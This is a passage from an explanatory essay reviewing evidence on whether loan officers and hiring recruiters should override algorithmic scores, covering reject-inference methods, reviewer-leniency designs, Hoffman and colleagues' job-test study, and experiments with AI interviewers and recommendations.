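| Two-step Heckman model | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Kozodoi and colleagues' method | 0.817 | 22.1% |

The established methods barely improve on making no correction for the missing outcomes, and the new one prevents fewer than two bad loans in a hundred. Monedo's approvals were fully automated, so this test also included no overrides. In simulations, Kozodoi and colleagues replaced some of the scorecard's decisions with choices based on a hidden characteristic. The Heckman model did better than their own method only when more than 20% of decisions were overridden. They doubt that automated lenders ever reach that share, but think some banks might.

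They gained more from correcting the accuracy estimate. Their procedure assigns each rejected applicant a random outcome, using the probability implied by an earlier score, then measures the model's accuracy on all applicants and averages the results over many repetitions. On the Monedo data, the typical error in the estimated AUC fell from 0.123 to 0.011. They calculate that a lender using the corrected estimates to choose its approval rate would earn about 8% more profit. However, the earlier score doesn't reflect an officer's reasons for refusing someone, and the estimates became less accurate in the simulations with overrides, though they were still better than estimates from accepted applicants alone.

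### Accepting some applicants at random

The lender can also obtain the missing outcomes by approving some rejected applicants at random. Because they are chosen by chance, soft information cannot distort the result, provided that officers cannot remove applicants they dislike and the borrowers get ordinary terms. The default rate for refused applicants depends on those terms, since people who would repay €500 might not repay €5,000. To test high-side overrides, a lender can have officers record their refusals and then approve a few of those applicants by lottery. It can also randomise who or what makes the decision, as in a later experiment with auto loans.

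Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *The Illusion of Improvement*, simulate a lender that keeps retraining its model on borrowers the model itself approved. In their experiments, approving 2–5% of rejected applicants was enough to show how serious the resulting distortion was, at almost no cost. But the policy looked like a mistake by ordinary accuracy measures, so a lender that judged it by accuracy alone would cancel it.

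Small lenders will find it harder to learn from lending to a random sample of refused applicants. In the invented example, 3% of the 900 refused applicants is 27 loans. If the true default rate is 12%, an estimate from 27 loans has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, too wide to distinguish 12% from 8%. Getting the margin down to 4 points takes roughly 250 loans, of which about 30 would default. Those losses would be tolerable for small personal loans but much less so for mortgages. Employers face a similar cost with random hires, though random interviews are cheaper.

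Repayment data from a sample of low scorers can also go out of date. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies models whose publication changes who applies. If borrowers learn that a lender has become more lenient towards low scorers, next year's low-scoring applicants may differ from those it sampled.

### Comparing lenient and strict reviewers

Loan officers differ in how readily they approve applicants, so a lender that assigns cases at random has something close to an experiment. An applicant refused by one officer might have been approved by another, and the lender would then have seen whether they repaid. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) treats the assignment of an officer as an *instrument*, meaning something that influences the decision and affects the outcome only through that decision.

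Suppose two officers each receive 1,000 similar applications. The strict one approves 400, of whom 32 default (8%). The lenient one approves 600, of whom 60 default (10%). The lenient officer's extra 200 approvals came with 28 extra defaults, so the marginal applicants defaulted at 14%, well above either average.

Besides similar caseloads, that calculation requires that the officers be equally good at judging people and that the lenient one approve anyone the strict one would. If their skill differs, some of the 28 extra defaults come from worse judgement rather than leniency. Soft information can easily break the second condition. If the strict officer cares about a steady job history and the lenient one about how frankly applicants discuss their debts, each will approve people the other would refuse, and the "extra 200" are no longer an identifiable group.

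Lakkaraju and colleagues' *contraction* method uses the same differences in leniency to compare a model with human reviewers. It starts with the lenient officer's 600 approvals, whose outcomes are all known, and removes those with the highest predicted risk under the model until 400 are left. If 36 of the 60 defaulters are among the 200 removed, 24 remain among the 400, a default rate of 6%. The strict officer's default rate was 8% at the same approval rate, so the model appears to do better.

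But the model chose only from applicants the lenient officer had already approved. If that officer turned away people who looked fine on paper but seemed dishonest in conversation, the model could not have approved them. The 6% would then reflect both the officer's screening and the model's, and the model alone might have done worse than the strict officer. The method also cannot test approval rates above the lenient officer's 60%.

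If every reviewer rejects a certain kind of applicant, researchers can't use differences between reviewers to estimate what those applicants' outcomes would have been. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, suggest using the reviewers' agreement to fill in the missing outcomes. This is reasonable if the reviewers agree because they are right, but a shared prejudice would produce the same pattern in the data.

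Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, compare the same lenders at different times. Under the US Community Reinvestment Act, regulators periodically examine whether banks serve all parts of their communities, and banks lend more just before an exam. The extra borrowers are the marginal ones, and Blattner and Nelson use the gap between their default rate and the average to estimate how much lenders learn from screening. If lenders learned nothing, marginal borrowers would be no riskier than average ones. The more lenders learn, the wider the gap at a given approval rate. The method works only if an upcoming exam changes how many people a bank approves, but not how risky the applicants are or how well the bank judges them.

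### Repayment of other loans

Many applicants rejected by one lender are repaying loans from another. In their second approach, Blattner and Nelson follow mortgage applicants through credit bureau records for 2009 to 2017, from a panel of 50 million consumers. They infer an application from a mortgage lender's credit inquiry, and a rejection if no new mortgage appears in the next three quarters. More than 90% of the applicants had some other loan. They count an applicant as having defaulted if she fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity line within two years of applying.

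The researchers chose 90 days late as the cutoff for card default by checking approved applicants, for whom they could see both card and mortgage defaults. Counting a single missed card payment as a default catches more of the people who later default on a mortgage, but it also flags many who do not.

The check cannot show that the same relationship holds for people who were refused, because they have no new mortgage to pay and so have more money for the card bill. The problem is worse when loan officers use soft information. An officer who suspects that an applicant's overtime is about to end may rightly refuse a mortgage costing $2,000 a month, and the applicant may go on paying $50 a month on a card without trouble. The refusal then looks like a mistake if it is judged by the card record. Some of the applicants counted as rejected will also have changed their minds about buying. The method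 is more convincing when the other loan is more like the one refused. Crook and Banasik cite a study of business leases in which using rejected applicants' records with other lenders brought the estimated share of bad cases considerably closer to the truth.

### Bounds

An analyst who doesn't trust any of these assumptions can report a range of possible default rates, but without assumptions the range is very wide. In LendingClub's 2012 data, 8,644 borrowers defaulted. The default rate across all applicants is 2.2% if every rejected applicant would have repaid, and 89% if every one would have defaulted.

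A modest assumption narrows the range of possible default rates among refused applicants. Bücker supposes that, among applicants with the same recorded facts, those who would repay were at most 1.65 times as likely to be accepted as those who would default. If the reverse limit also holds, the default rate of the refused applicants among the 1,000 low scorers is between 4.7% and 13.1%. That range includes the true rate of 12%, but also rates that would mean the officers did worse than random selection. Bücker also applied his assumption to the bank's existing customers. Of nine scorecard coefficients that had looked statistically significant among accepted applicants, only the one for the worst credit-bureau grade was still clearly positive or negative after he allowed for sampling error.

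The limit of 1.65 is a guess about how much officers know that the file leaves out. If their soft information is stronger than that, the refused applicants' true default rate can lie outside the range. The range also always includes 8%, the rate at which these applicants would have defaulted if the officers had chosen blindly, because it allows for the possibility that officers know nothing extra. A lender can use such bounds to see how much its verdict on overrides depends on its assumptions, but it needs outcomes from some of the applicants its officers turned away to show that they have any skill.

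## Company records of hiring managers who overruled job tests

Hoffman and colleagues used records from 15 companies that had bought the same job test to compare managers who often overruled it with managers who chose from similar applicants but rarely overruled it. They compared managers because an employer cannot know how long the applicants it rejected would have stayed.

All 15 companies used the test to fill the same kind of low-skilled service job. Hoffman and colleagues could not reveal the job, but they liken it to data entry, marking standardised tests or call-centre work. Employees worked alone on a single task, and most left quickly. Among those who left before the data ended, the median stay was 99 days, including the first weeks of paid training.

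Applicants spent 30 to 60 minutes online answering questions about their computer skills, their personality and how they would handle problems at work, and trying out part of the job. The provider's algorithm, which gave a lot of weight to predicting who would quit, used the answers to rate 48% of applicants green, 32% yellow and 20% red. Among employees who had left, those rated green had stayed 122 days on average, compared with 110 for yellow and 92 for red.

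The firms encouraged managers to consider the colours but gave them a lot of freedom to hire the people they preferred. These managers were recruiters, who generally did not supervise the people they hired. After testing began, 445 of them made 91,319 hires from about 403,000 applicants. The records also cover 174,329 hires made before testing.

### Gains from the test itself

The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare people hired in the same month at locations with and without it. After adjusting for differences between locations, local unemployment and other trends, they found that testing increased the time employees stayed in the job by 0.23 log points, or about 26%. The chance that a new employee would last a year rose by 7.5 percentage points. Firms that bought the test probably expected to benefit from it, so other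 firms might gain less.

Autor and Scarborough (2008), in *Does Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?*, had earlier studied a US retail chain that switched 1,363 stores from informal hiring to a computerised personality test within a year. Tenure rose by 10–12%. The two studies' estimates differ partly because of method, since Hoffman and colleagues get about 14% when they look only at employees who had already left. Minority applicants to the retail chain scored worse on the test, but the racial mix of its hires did not change.

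The chain also limited overrides. According to the working-paper version, *Will Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?* (2004), it rated the lowest-scoring quarter of applicants red and strongly discouraged store managers from hiring them. Fewer than 1% of hires had a red rating. Managers could otherwise interview and choose much as before. This policy is close to the compromise that economic models favour, with a near-ban on hiring the lowest scorers and discretion over the rest. But every store had the same policy, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the near-ban and how much from giving managers better information.

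A test can improve hiring even if managers overrule it too often or too rarely. To find out which was happening, Hoffman and colleagues needed to measure how often each manager overruled the test.

### Counting exceptions

They first grouped applicants into pools. A pool contains everyone whom one manager was considering at one location in one month, 260 people on average. Within a pool, they counted a violation for every pair in which the manager hired one applicant and left out another with a better colour. They then divided by the largest number of violations the manager could have made while filling the same number of jobs from the same pool:

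exception rate = [yellows hired × greens not hired + reds hired × (greens not hired + yellows not hired)] / maximum possible violations

Suppose 10 green, 6 yellow and 4 red applicants compete for five jobs, and the manager hires 3 greens and 2 yellows. Each of the 2 yellows was hired ahead of the 7 remaining greens, which makes 14 violations. She would have made the most violations by hiring all 4 reds and 1 yellow. The yellow would have been hired ahead of 10 greens, and each red ahead of 10 greens and 5 yellows, for a total of 10 + 60 = 70. Her exception rate is 14/70, or 0.20.

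Dividing by the maximum allows a fair comparison between managers with large and small applicant pools. Two-fifths of her hires were exceptions, but her exception rate was 0.20 because the rate is a share of the maximum possible violations, not of hires. If she had ignored the test and picked five people at random, she would have made about 24 violations on average, a rate of 0.35.

The average violation rate in the company data was 22%. In the pools that produced 86% of hires, managers made fewer violations than random choice would have, so most were paying some attention to the test. Hoffman and colleagues averaged each manager's rate across all of that manager's pools, typically 18, and found a standard deviation between managers of about 10 percentage points.

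### Shorter stays under managers who made more exceptions

The main comparison is between managers at the same location who were hiring from similar pools. A manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people whose stays were about 6% shorter, a difference of roughly six days on a 99-day stay. The estimate is statistically significant, though not by a wide margin.

The test also helped least at locations where managers went on to make the most exceptions. At a location with an average exception rate, it lengthened stays by 0.23 log points. Each standard deviation above the average took away 0.14 of that, leaving a gain of about 10%, while a location one standard deviation below the average gained about 46%. (One sentence in the paper has this the wrong way round and credits the locations with the most exceptions with the largest gains, but the table of estimates contradicts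 it.)

Under the study's model, these results imply that at least some managers were biased or mistaken. In the version published in 2018, Hoffman and colleagues write that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken, "not only because they have superior private information".

Some applicants whom managers passed over were hired later, so their time in the job could be compared with that of the people chosen ahead of them. A manager might hire a yellow applicant in March, leave a green one waiting, and then hire the green one in April. If she had good reasons for preferring the yellow applicant, that person should have stayed longer. Greens instead stayed about 4% longer than the yellows chosen ahead of them, although a difference that small could be chance. The results for red hires are clearer. Greens passed over for reds stayed about 14% longer than those reds,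 and yellows passed over for reds about 12% longer.

So the evidence against hiring reds is stronger than the evidence against hiring yellows, but hiring yellows was much more common. Managers hired 18% of yellow applicants and 8% of reds. The comparison also leaves out all green applicants who were never hired. Managers may have correctly rejected some of them as unsuitable, and those decisions do not appear in the data.

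### Other explanations for the result

The records show who started work, but not who received an offer. If all the green applicants turn a job down and the manager then hires a yellow one, she appears to have made an exception even though she had no choice. This probably happens most where green applicants have better options, and workers may also leave jobs sooner in those places. Hoffman and colleagues therefore controlled for location and local unemployment. They also repeated the analysis on only the pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where a manager is less likely to run out of green applicants. The link between exceptions and short stays was nearly twice as strong in these pools, which account for 84% of hires.

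That deals with bad luck in a particular month, but not with managers who are persistently worse at getting applicants to accept offers. A recruiter who takes three weeks to reply to applicants will lose many good ones to other employers. Her records will show many exceptions and many hires who left soon, even if she chose sensibly among the applicants who remained. Taking away her discretion would not fix the firm's problem.

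Applicants of the same colour can also differ. In a month when the greens are unusually weak, a manager may be right to hire yellows, and her hires will still leave sooner than usual. Averaging over many pools removes much of this variation, unless some managers regularly get weaker applicants than colleagues at the same location. Hoffman and colleagues also checked whether the test was less useful in some places. They compared locations by past tenure, unemployment, number of applicants and exception rate. In every kind of location, greens stayed longer than yellows, and yellows stayed longer than reds.

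One of these checks bears on how good managers' private information was. Yellow applicants hired by managers who often overruled the test stayed about as long as other managers' yellow hires, and their red hires, if anything, left sooner. If these managers had been good at spotting talented yellow applicants, their yellow hires should have stayed longer.

A manager might also knowingly choose someone who will leave sooner but work faster, which tenure data would not show. Six of the firms recorded output per hour, covering about a quarter of all hires. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, the employees they hired completed 0.11 fewer tasks per hour, against an average of 8.4. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the data rule out an improvement of more than about 1%. The output figures cover only people who finished their training, and they measure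 speed rather than quality.

The results depend more than they should on how exceptions are counted. Hoffman and colleagues tried three other measures. One compares the number of violations with the number expected from random hiring, and its results are much like the original ones. The other two assign two points to each green hire and one to each yellow, then compare the total with either the highest possible score or the score expected from random hiring. Seven of the eight estimates from these two measures still link exceptions to shorter stays, but half of the eight are not statistically significant. Hoffman and colleagues call their results generally robust, which seems fair for the direction of the effect but slightly overstated for its size.

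The records also do not always show who made the decision. Many applicants dealt with more than one recruiter, and the study assigns each of these applicants to the recruiter they had most contact with. At one of the firms, recruiters usually recommended a candidate to another manager, who made the final choice. Attributing decisions to the wrong person would probably hide real differences between managers rather than create false ones, but it makes it harder to use the figures to judge any individual.

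### What a firm could do with the result

Even if all these answers are right, the study compares managers who made more exceptions with managers who made fewer. It did not randomly remove discretion from some of them. Most of the comparison is between managers with exception rates of, say, 15% and 30%, so it is weak evidence about what would happen if managers made no exceptions. As the earlier example with green and yellow applicants showed, a manager can make too many exceptions and still do better than the test alone. A manager's exceptions may have a poor average result because a few excellent choices are combined with a larger number of bad ones.

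Hoffman and colleagues suggest that firms might limit discretion, particularly for the managers who make the most exceptions, or replace those managers with less biased ones. Firms could also tell managers how their past hires turned out, or link pay more closely to results. They warn that limits could demoralise managers and would be a mistake for those who have valuable information.

Feedback seems particularly promising here, because recruiters who don't work with the people they hire have few chances to discover their mistakes. A team leader who hires badly deals with the consequences every day. She may also know which applicants would get on with her and her team, which matters less when people work alone. For both reasons, the results may not apply to managers who hire their own staff.

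### Skilled jobs

Hoffman and colleagues acknowledge that a private impression may be worth more when the work is complex. They cite research by Li and Agha in which expert reviewers' judgements of scientific grant proposals contained information about quality that CVs and other numerical measures missed. Of two other studies they cite, one found that supervisors' discretion in managing performance was valuable in a high-skilled service profession, and the other found that employees' opinions of their managers matched hard outcomes. None of the three studies is about hiring, and in the last two the people giving opinions had worked with the person they were judging.

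*Hiring as Exploration*, by Li, Raymond and Bergman, studies 88,666 applications made between 2016 and 2019 for skilled jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science at a Fortune 500 company. Recruiters rejected 95% of the applications. The company's own professionals interviewed the remaining applicants and rejected most of them. About 10% of the people interviewed ended up with a job.

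The researchers trained two algorithms on applicants interviewed in 2016 and 2017 to predict who would be hired if interviewed, then had them choose among later applicants. The first picks the people with the best predicted chances. The second adds a bonus for applicants unlike those it has already seen, because interviewing them teaches it more. This second algorithm ranks people roughly by the top of the plausible range for their chances rather than the middle. The recruiters never saw either set of scores, so they were not overriding the algorithms when they chose differently, but the data still show whose choices turned out better.

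The researchers estimate that 32% of the first algorithm's choices and 27% of the second's would have been hired, compared with 10% of the recruiters' choices. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 9.4% of the people recruiters chose to interview, 4.2% of the first algorithm's choices and 24.3% of the second's.

The estimates of 32% and 27% rely on reweighting the applicants who had interviews. A second comparison avoids reweighting by using only interviewed applicants. The researchers modelled the recruiters' preferences and looked at cases where this model disagreed with the first algorithm. Depending on how selective the model and the algorithm were, the company hired 5–7% of the applicants whom only the recruiter model favoured and 17–19% of those whom only the algorithm favoured.

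The usual weakness of reweighting is that reviewers may have had good reasons the records leave out. That is less of a worry here because recruiters never met the applicants and saw little that was not in the data. *Hiring as Exploration* also tests for it by comparing strict and lenient recruiters, to whom the company assigned applications at random. The applicants strict recruiters chose were no more likely to be hired than those lenient recruiters chose, though they should have been if recruiters were good at spotting talent.

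Other evidence on skilled hiring also casts doubt on human judgment. *Hiring as Exploration* cites a study by Yu and Kuncel in which expert human resource managers' ratings of candidates were only weakly related to later performance. It also cites work by Lerner on software engineering jobs, where recruiters spent a median of 31 seconds on each résumé and their rankings were poor predictors of who would be hired.

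This makes it hard to argue that human judgement beats an algorithm whenever the job is skilled. But someone who reads a résumé for half a minute has almost no soft information to add, so résumé screening is a poor place to look for the benefits of discretion. The measure of success also depends on human judgement, because an applicant counts as a good choice if the company's interviewers wanted her and she accepted. The algorithms were trained to predict that outcome. Among employees with performance ratings and promotion records, the algorithms' scores were more closely related to later success than the recruiter model's were, but the sample is small. The interviewers met the applicants and could have used soft information, but the study doesn't test whether they chose well.

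## Experiments with recruiters who see algorithmic recommendations

Company records show what happened when managers overruled a test, but those managers decided for themselves how often to do it. An experiment could test overrides directly by showing all of an employer's recruiters the same recommendations and letting only some of them, chosen at random, decide differently. None of the five experiments below does quite that. Most of them change what recruiters know or which applicants reach the next stage, so their results provide only indirect evidence about overrides.

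### Interviews for applicants whom screeners rejected

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) describes a trial at a large company that was hiring software engineers. The company had trained an algorithm on past applications to predict who would get a job offer. Over about a year, the algorithm scored some 40,000 new applicants and gave about 800 of them at least a 10% chance of an offer. A randomly chosen half of these 800 automatically got an interview. The other half went through the usual process, in which experienced screeners read each résumé and decided whom to interview. Screeners did not know about the algorithm, and interviewers did not know how a candidate had reached them. The company made an offer to everyone who passed the interview.

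Screeners chose about half of the algorithm's candidates without prompting. For every 100 candidates the algorithm picked, guaranteeing an interview led to 30 more interviews and about 11 more offers, since 37% of the extra candidates passed. When screeners rejected the algorithm's candidates, they most often cited a lack of qualifications.

The extra candidates were also 14% more likely to pass than those whom both the algorithm and the screeners chose. If screeners had seen something useful in the résumés that the algorithm missed, candidates with both approvals should have done better. The extra candidates who joined the company were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, although Cowgill's measures include lines of code added and deleted, which he calls rudimentary.

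The trial supplies the missing outcomes of rejected applicants, but the screeners had not seen a score, so their rejections only resemble high-side overrides. A screener who knew that the algorithm rated a candidate highly might have reread the résumé. Cowgill reports that screeners who were told the algorithm's assessment chose to defer to it. If they always do so, the right to override does not change any decisions.

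### How inconsistent decisions help a model learn

Cowgill argues that an algorithm trained on screeners' own decisions can improve on them because screeners are inconsistent. Depending on their mood or on who reads the application, they sometimes interview people they would usually reject, and the company then finds out how those people perform.

Suppose 60% of applicants from little-known colleges would pass an interview, compared with 20% of those from famous ones. For each interview slot, recruiters choose between one applicant from each group, and they usually prefer the one from the famous college. Like the records in Cowgill's trial, the company's records count everyone who received no offer as a failure, including people it never interviewed. If recruiters choose the applicant from the little-known college with probability q, the algorithm will estimate a success rate of 0.6q for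 applicants from little-known colleges and 0.2(1 − q) for those from famous ones. It then always picks the group with the higher estimate.

| How often recruiters choose the little-known college | Estimated success, little-known college | Estimated success, famous college | Pass rate under recruiters | Pass rate under the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12% | 16% | 28% | 20% |
| 30% | 18% | 14% | 32% | 60% |

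In this example, the algorithm corrects the recruiters' bias if q is above 25%. Below that, it worsens the bias by copying it and removing the exceptions that occurred by chance. In the trial, the largest gains came from candidates whom screeners seldom chose but judged inconsistently, which fits the theory.

The model assumes that screeners know nothing useful that is missing from the file. If they do, the algorithm may overrate applicants who resemble the ones the screeners chose, as with reweighting. Even bad overrides can have some value as data because they create variation, which a firm loses if it bans them. Cowgill notes that deliberate experiments are a more efficient way to get this variation.

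### Attention and deference

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether recruiters pay less attention when an algorithm's recommendations are better. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each for a software engineering job and decide whom to call for an interview. He randomly assigned them a perfect algorithm, a good one, a weaker one or none, and told them which they had. The applications were based on people in an OECD survey that had measured their mathematical skills, and the recruiters had to judge candidates on mathematical ability alone. Dell'Acqua could therefore check every decision, including rejections.

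Recruiters with the better algorithms judged candidates less accurately than recruiters with the weaker one. Those with the weaker algorithm spent longer on each résumé and were less likely to accept its recommendation automatically. They also got better at working with it over time.

His model explains why this can be rational for the recruiter. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to her, and careful review always finds the right answer but takes effort that she counts as a loss of 0.1. If the recommendation is right 80% of the time, she does the review, because 0.9 is better than 0.8. If it is right 95% of the time, she accepts it without review. Her employer gets 95% of decisions right with the better tool and 100% with the worse one. This result depends on how accurate careful review is. If review found the right answer only 92% of the time, she would still do it with the worse tool,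 but the employer would get more correct decisions with the better one.

Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference. They improved on the weaker algorithm's advice but did worse than inexperienced colleagues when they had better algorithms. Inattention cannot fully explain this, since a recruiter who blindly followed a perfect algorithm would make no mistakes. Some experienced recruiters must have overruled good advice. Experience is therefore a poor reason to give someone more discretion unless the firm also considers how good the algorithm's score is.

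Reviewers may also follow bad advice. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports a University of Washington experiment in which 528 people chose candidates for 16 occupations with help from simulated AI models, some of which favoured particular racial groups. Names and membership of affinity groups indicated each candidate's race, and the researchers controlled the quality of the résumés. The participants made the final choices, but the job applications were not real.

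Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one, according to HR Dive. With a moderately biased AI, their choices matched its preferences. With a severely biased AI, they picked its preferred candidates about 90% of the time, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. HRD also cites a survey in which 80% of organisations that use AI hiring tools said they never reject a candidate without human review.

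These participants were not necessarily careless, since accepting the AI's choice between two about equally good candidates is not an obvious mistake. The bias appears only across many decisions, so someone who reviews one case at a time may never see a reason to override. An employer that relies on human review to catch this kind of bias would also need to look for patterns in the recommendations.

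Neither experiment can reveal much about agency problems. The participants had no friends among the candidates, no vacancies to fill and no prospect of working with the people they chose. Dell'Acqua's recruiters had an incentive to be accurate, but a recruiter in a real firm may also have to meet a hiring target or answer for a bad hire.

### Shortlists based on AI interviews

In *Better Together*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) studied real vacancies using an AI interviewer made by the recruitment company micro1. Two of the four researchers have ties to the company. Candidates talk to the AI for 30 to 40 minutes, and it produces a report that rates each required skill as "not familiar", junior, mid-level or senior. A recruiter uses the report to draw up a shortlist. A hiring manager, who sees the résumé but not the report, then interviews the shortlisted candidates and decides who passes.

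The 2025 version of the study reported one experiment, and the researchers later added another, called Experiment 1. In it, they tested the effect of showing recruiters the AI interview report. The 1,108 candidates had applied for four kinds of junior technical job, and all had already completed the AI interview. The researchers randomly divided them between recruiters who saw the reports and recruiters who saw only résumés.

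To test the whole process, Experiment 2 (the original one) randomly assigned 34,493 applicants for a junior software job to either ordinary résumé screening or a process that began with an invitation to the AI interview. Recruiters chose 35 finalists from each group.

| | Experiment 1: report | Experiment 2: whole process |
|---|---|---|
| Finalists in both groups | 140 | 70 |
| Pass rate without AI | 28.6% | 34.3% |
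| Gain with AI | 17.5 points | 20.0 points |
| Standard error | 8.5 points | 11.8 points |
| Chance of a gap this large if AI made no difference | 3.4% | 14.9% |

These figures count finalists who missed the last interview as failures. The gain in Experiment 1 is probably real but could be anywhere from about 1 to 34 points. In Experiment 2, 19 of 35 finalists passed with AI and 12 of 35 passed without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

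Aka and colleagues get larger gains, of 28.7 and 26.2 points, when they adjust for finalists' characteristics, including a software-generated résumé score. But recruiters who saw the reports chose people with lower résumé scores, which is part of the effect the experiment was meant to measure. The unadjusted figures therefore better reflect how much the shortlists improved.

Another weakness of Experiment 1 is that each recruiter saw candidates from only one group, so part of the gap could reflect differences in the recruiters' skill.

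In Experiment 2, the two groups of candidates were also no longer comparable. Only a quarter of those invited to the AI interview completed it, and they may have been more eager to find work. Even those who completed it and failed were more likely to report a new job on LinkedIn five months later than those who didn't complete it (21.1% vs. 16.0%). The AI group was also nearly three times as large, which gave recruiters more strong candidates to choose from. The researchers estimate that this could account for up to 4.5 points of the gain.

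The most useful evidence here on overrides comes from the recruiters who had the reports in Experiment 1. In effect, they overrode the résumé score more often. Their finalists' résumé scores were 5.55 points lower on average than those of the other finalists, who averaged about 92 out of 100. But their finalists were 25 percentage points more likely to be rated at least mid-level on every skill.

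They had good reason to do this, because résumés were unreliable. In Experiment 2, 21% of those who completed the AI interview had listed at least one required skill that the AI rated "not familiar". An independent developer who read 60 of the transcripts agreed with 96% of the AI's skill ratings. In micro1's past data, adding the AI's ratings to résumé information raised the AUC for predicting who would pass the final interview from 0.62 to 0.79 for junior jobs, and from 0.78 to 0.86 for others. The reports may therefore be less useful for hiring senior staff, whose records already show more of what they can do.

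However, the useful information came from another automated assessment, not from the recruiters' own impressions. Aka and colleagues had no group in which the AI's ratings alone determined the shortlist, so nobody knows whether the recruiters' choices were better or worse than the ratings alone would have produced. In Experiment 2, recruiters could shortlist any of the 25,536 people in the AI group, but they ignored everyone who had not finished the interview. Both experiments end at the final interview, so they do not show how well anyone did the job.

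### AI interviews with human decisions

In a much larger trial, Jabarian and Henkel (*Voice AI in Firms*, 2025) separated interviewing applicants from choosing among them. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that hires customer service staff in the Philippines for American and European companies. Of 67,056 eligible applications, the firm randomly assigned 40,103 to an interview with an AI voice agent and 13,557 to one with a human recruiter. It let the remaining applicants choose their interviewer, and 78% of those who made a choice picked the AI.

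A human recruiter made every hiring decision after reviewing the interview and the applicant's scores on a language and analytical test. When a recruiter conducted the interview, the same recruiter judged it. The AI asked questions from the same guide as the recruiters but did not recommend anyone.

| Share of all applicants who... | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
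| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Were still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

All three differences are too large to plausibly be due to chance. They also surprised the firm's recruiters, 48% of whom had predicted that retention would be lower after AI interviews and only 13% that it would be higher.

The retention figures suggest that recruiters were not simply more lenient towards people the AI had interviewed, although they could have been, since they had no fixed number of jobs to fill. Per 1,000 applicants, AI interviews led to about 10 more offers than human interviews and 8 more employees who stayed a month. After human interviews, only 53% of offers led to a month's employment. If recruiters had lowered their standards, the extra offers should have gone to weaker applicants, and fewer than 53% of them should have led to a month's employment.

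One likely reason is that the AI collected more relevant information. Its interviews covered 6.8 topics on average, compared with 5.5 for human interviewers. In a 2026 revision, Jabarian and Henkel argue that the AI's interviews were more consistent but still adapted to each applicant. They also report no decline in the productivity of the people hired. However, AI interviews took place sooner, which may have helped the firm keep good applicants in a market where people apply to several recruiters at once. Recruiters took about twice as long to review AI interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*.

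Recruiters relied less on their interview ratings and more on the language test when AI conducted the interview. Among people who applied in person, an interview rating one standard deviation higher was associated with an increase in the chance of an offer of 9.1 percentage points after a human interview and 4.4 points after an AI interview. For the language test, the increase was 10.8 points after a human interview and 13.6 points after an AI interview.

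This could mean that recruiters distrusted the AI, or that they trust any interview less when they weren't part of it. The trial cannot distinguish between these explanations, because no recruiter judged an interview conducted by a colleague.

The result weakens the argument that whoever collects soft information should also make the decision. These recruiters judged applicants from a recording and a transcript instead of a first-hand impression, and hiring outcomes improved. But the interviews were short and followed a guide, and the jobs were entry-level, so the same may not hold for senior posts.

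### Testing the override itself

An experiment on overrides needs a group in which the algorithm's choice is final, and employers have reasons to avoid that. In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, Zhao and Wei (2026) found nothing in 40 representative works on recruitment AI that establishes that firms can safely leave the final hiring decision to an automated system. Shortlisting is a lower-risk place to start because a person still interviews everyone on the list.

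Even then, an employer would need many more finalists than *Better Together* had. If half the finalists on an algorithm's shortlist pass, the employer would need about 390 finalists in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point improvement when recruiters can change the list. If recruiters replaced only one name in five, their replacements would have to pass 50 percentage points more often than the people they removed to produce that improvement.

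Studying only the cases where the recruiter and the algorithm disagree would be more efficient. Whenever a recruiter wants to replace one of the algorithm's choices, the employer could interview both candidates without telling the interviewer who chose whom. This would provide an outcome for each candidate and require one extra interview. The recruiters would need to keep their usual targets and responsibilities and choose as they normally do. If they knew the employer was checking every override, they might make only the ones that were easy to defend.

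## Bank records of soft information and loan officers' overrides

Recruiters who skim a résumé have little soft information to add to a score. Loan officers should have more, since many interview borrowers at length or have known them for years. Bank records can show whether this information predicts repayment and whether officers use it well when they override a score.

### Soft information and repayment

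Cornée studied 389 small loans from a French social bank whose borrowers were mainly social enterprises with little financial information. Soft information improved predictions of default, especially information about management quality. By comparing his results with earlier studies, he found that soft information is more valuable relative to hard information when the borrower is harder to assess from outside. Soft information had only moderate value after he subtracted the cost of collecting it.

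This is evidence for collecting soft information, but not necessarily for overrides. A bank that rates the management of every firm can put the rating into its model. It needs overrides only for knowledge it can't turn into a rating, and overrides help only if officers interpret that knowledge correctly.

*Essays on banking* (Mosk, 2014) used internal bank data and found that a bank's private information about small firms helps explain its loan officers' discretionary decisions. One chapter, written with Degryse, Liberti and Ongena, examines how banks use soft information to monitor these firms. Evidence that officers use private information doesn't show that their decisions are right, because an officer can consistently rely on a mistaken impression.

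*Rules Versus Discretion in Bank Lending Decisions* (Steffen, Puri and Rocholl, 2012) analysed more than a million loan applications to German savings banks. Officers used discretion widely, particularly for existing customers and applicants of medium credit quality. The paper found no evidence that loans approved at an officer's discretion performed differently from other loans.

That result is better than it sounds if the score would have rejected these borrowers. In the earlier example of 1,000 low scorers, the officers were skilled even though the loans they approved defaulted far more often than the lender's other loans. If discretionary loans perform as well as the rest, either the officers picked well from a riskier group or the score was too strict. Without outcomes for refused applicants, the comparison can't show which.

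The German officers used soft information mainly for customers with no credit history, such as young people. For customers who had a history, they relied mainly on hard information, such as heavy use of a credit line. A bank could add that hard information to its score and would then need fewer overrides.

### How officers misread soft information

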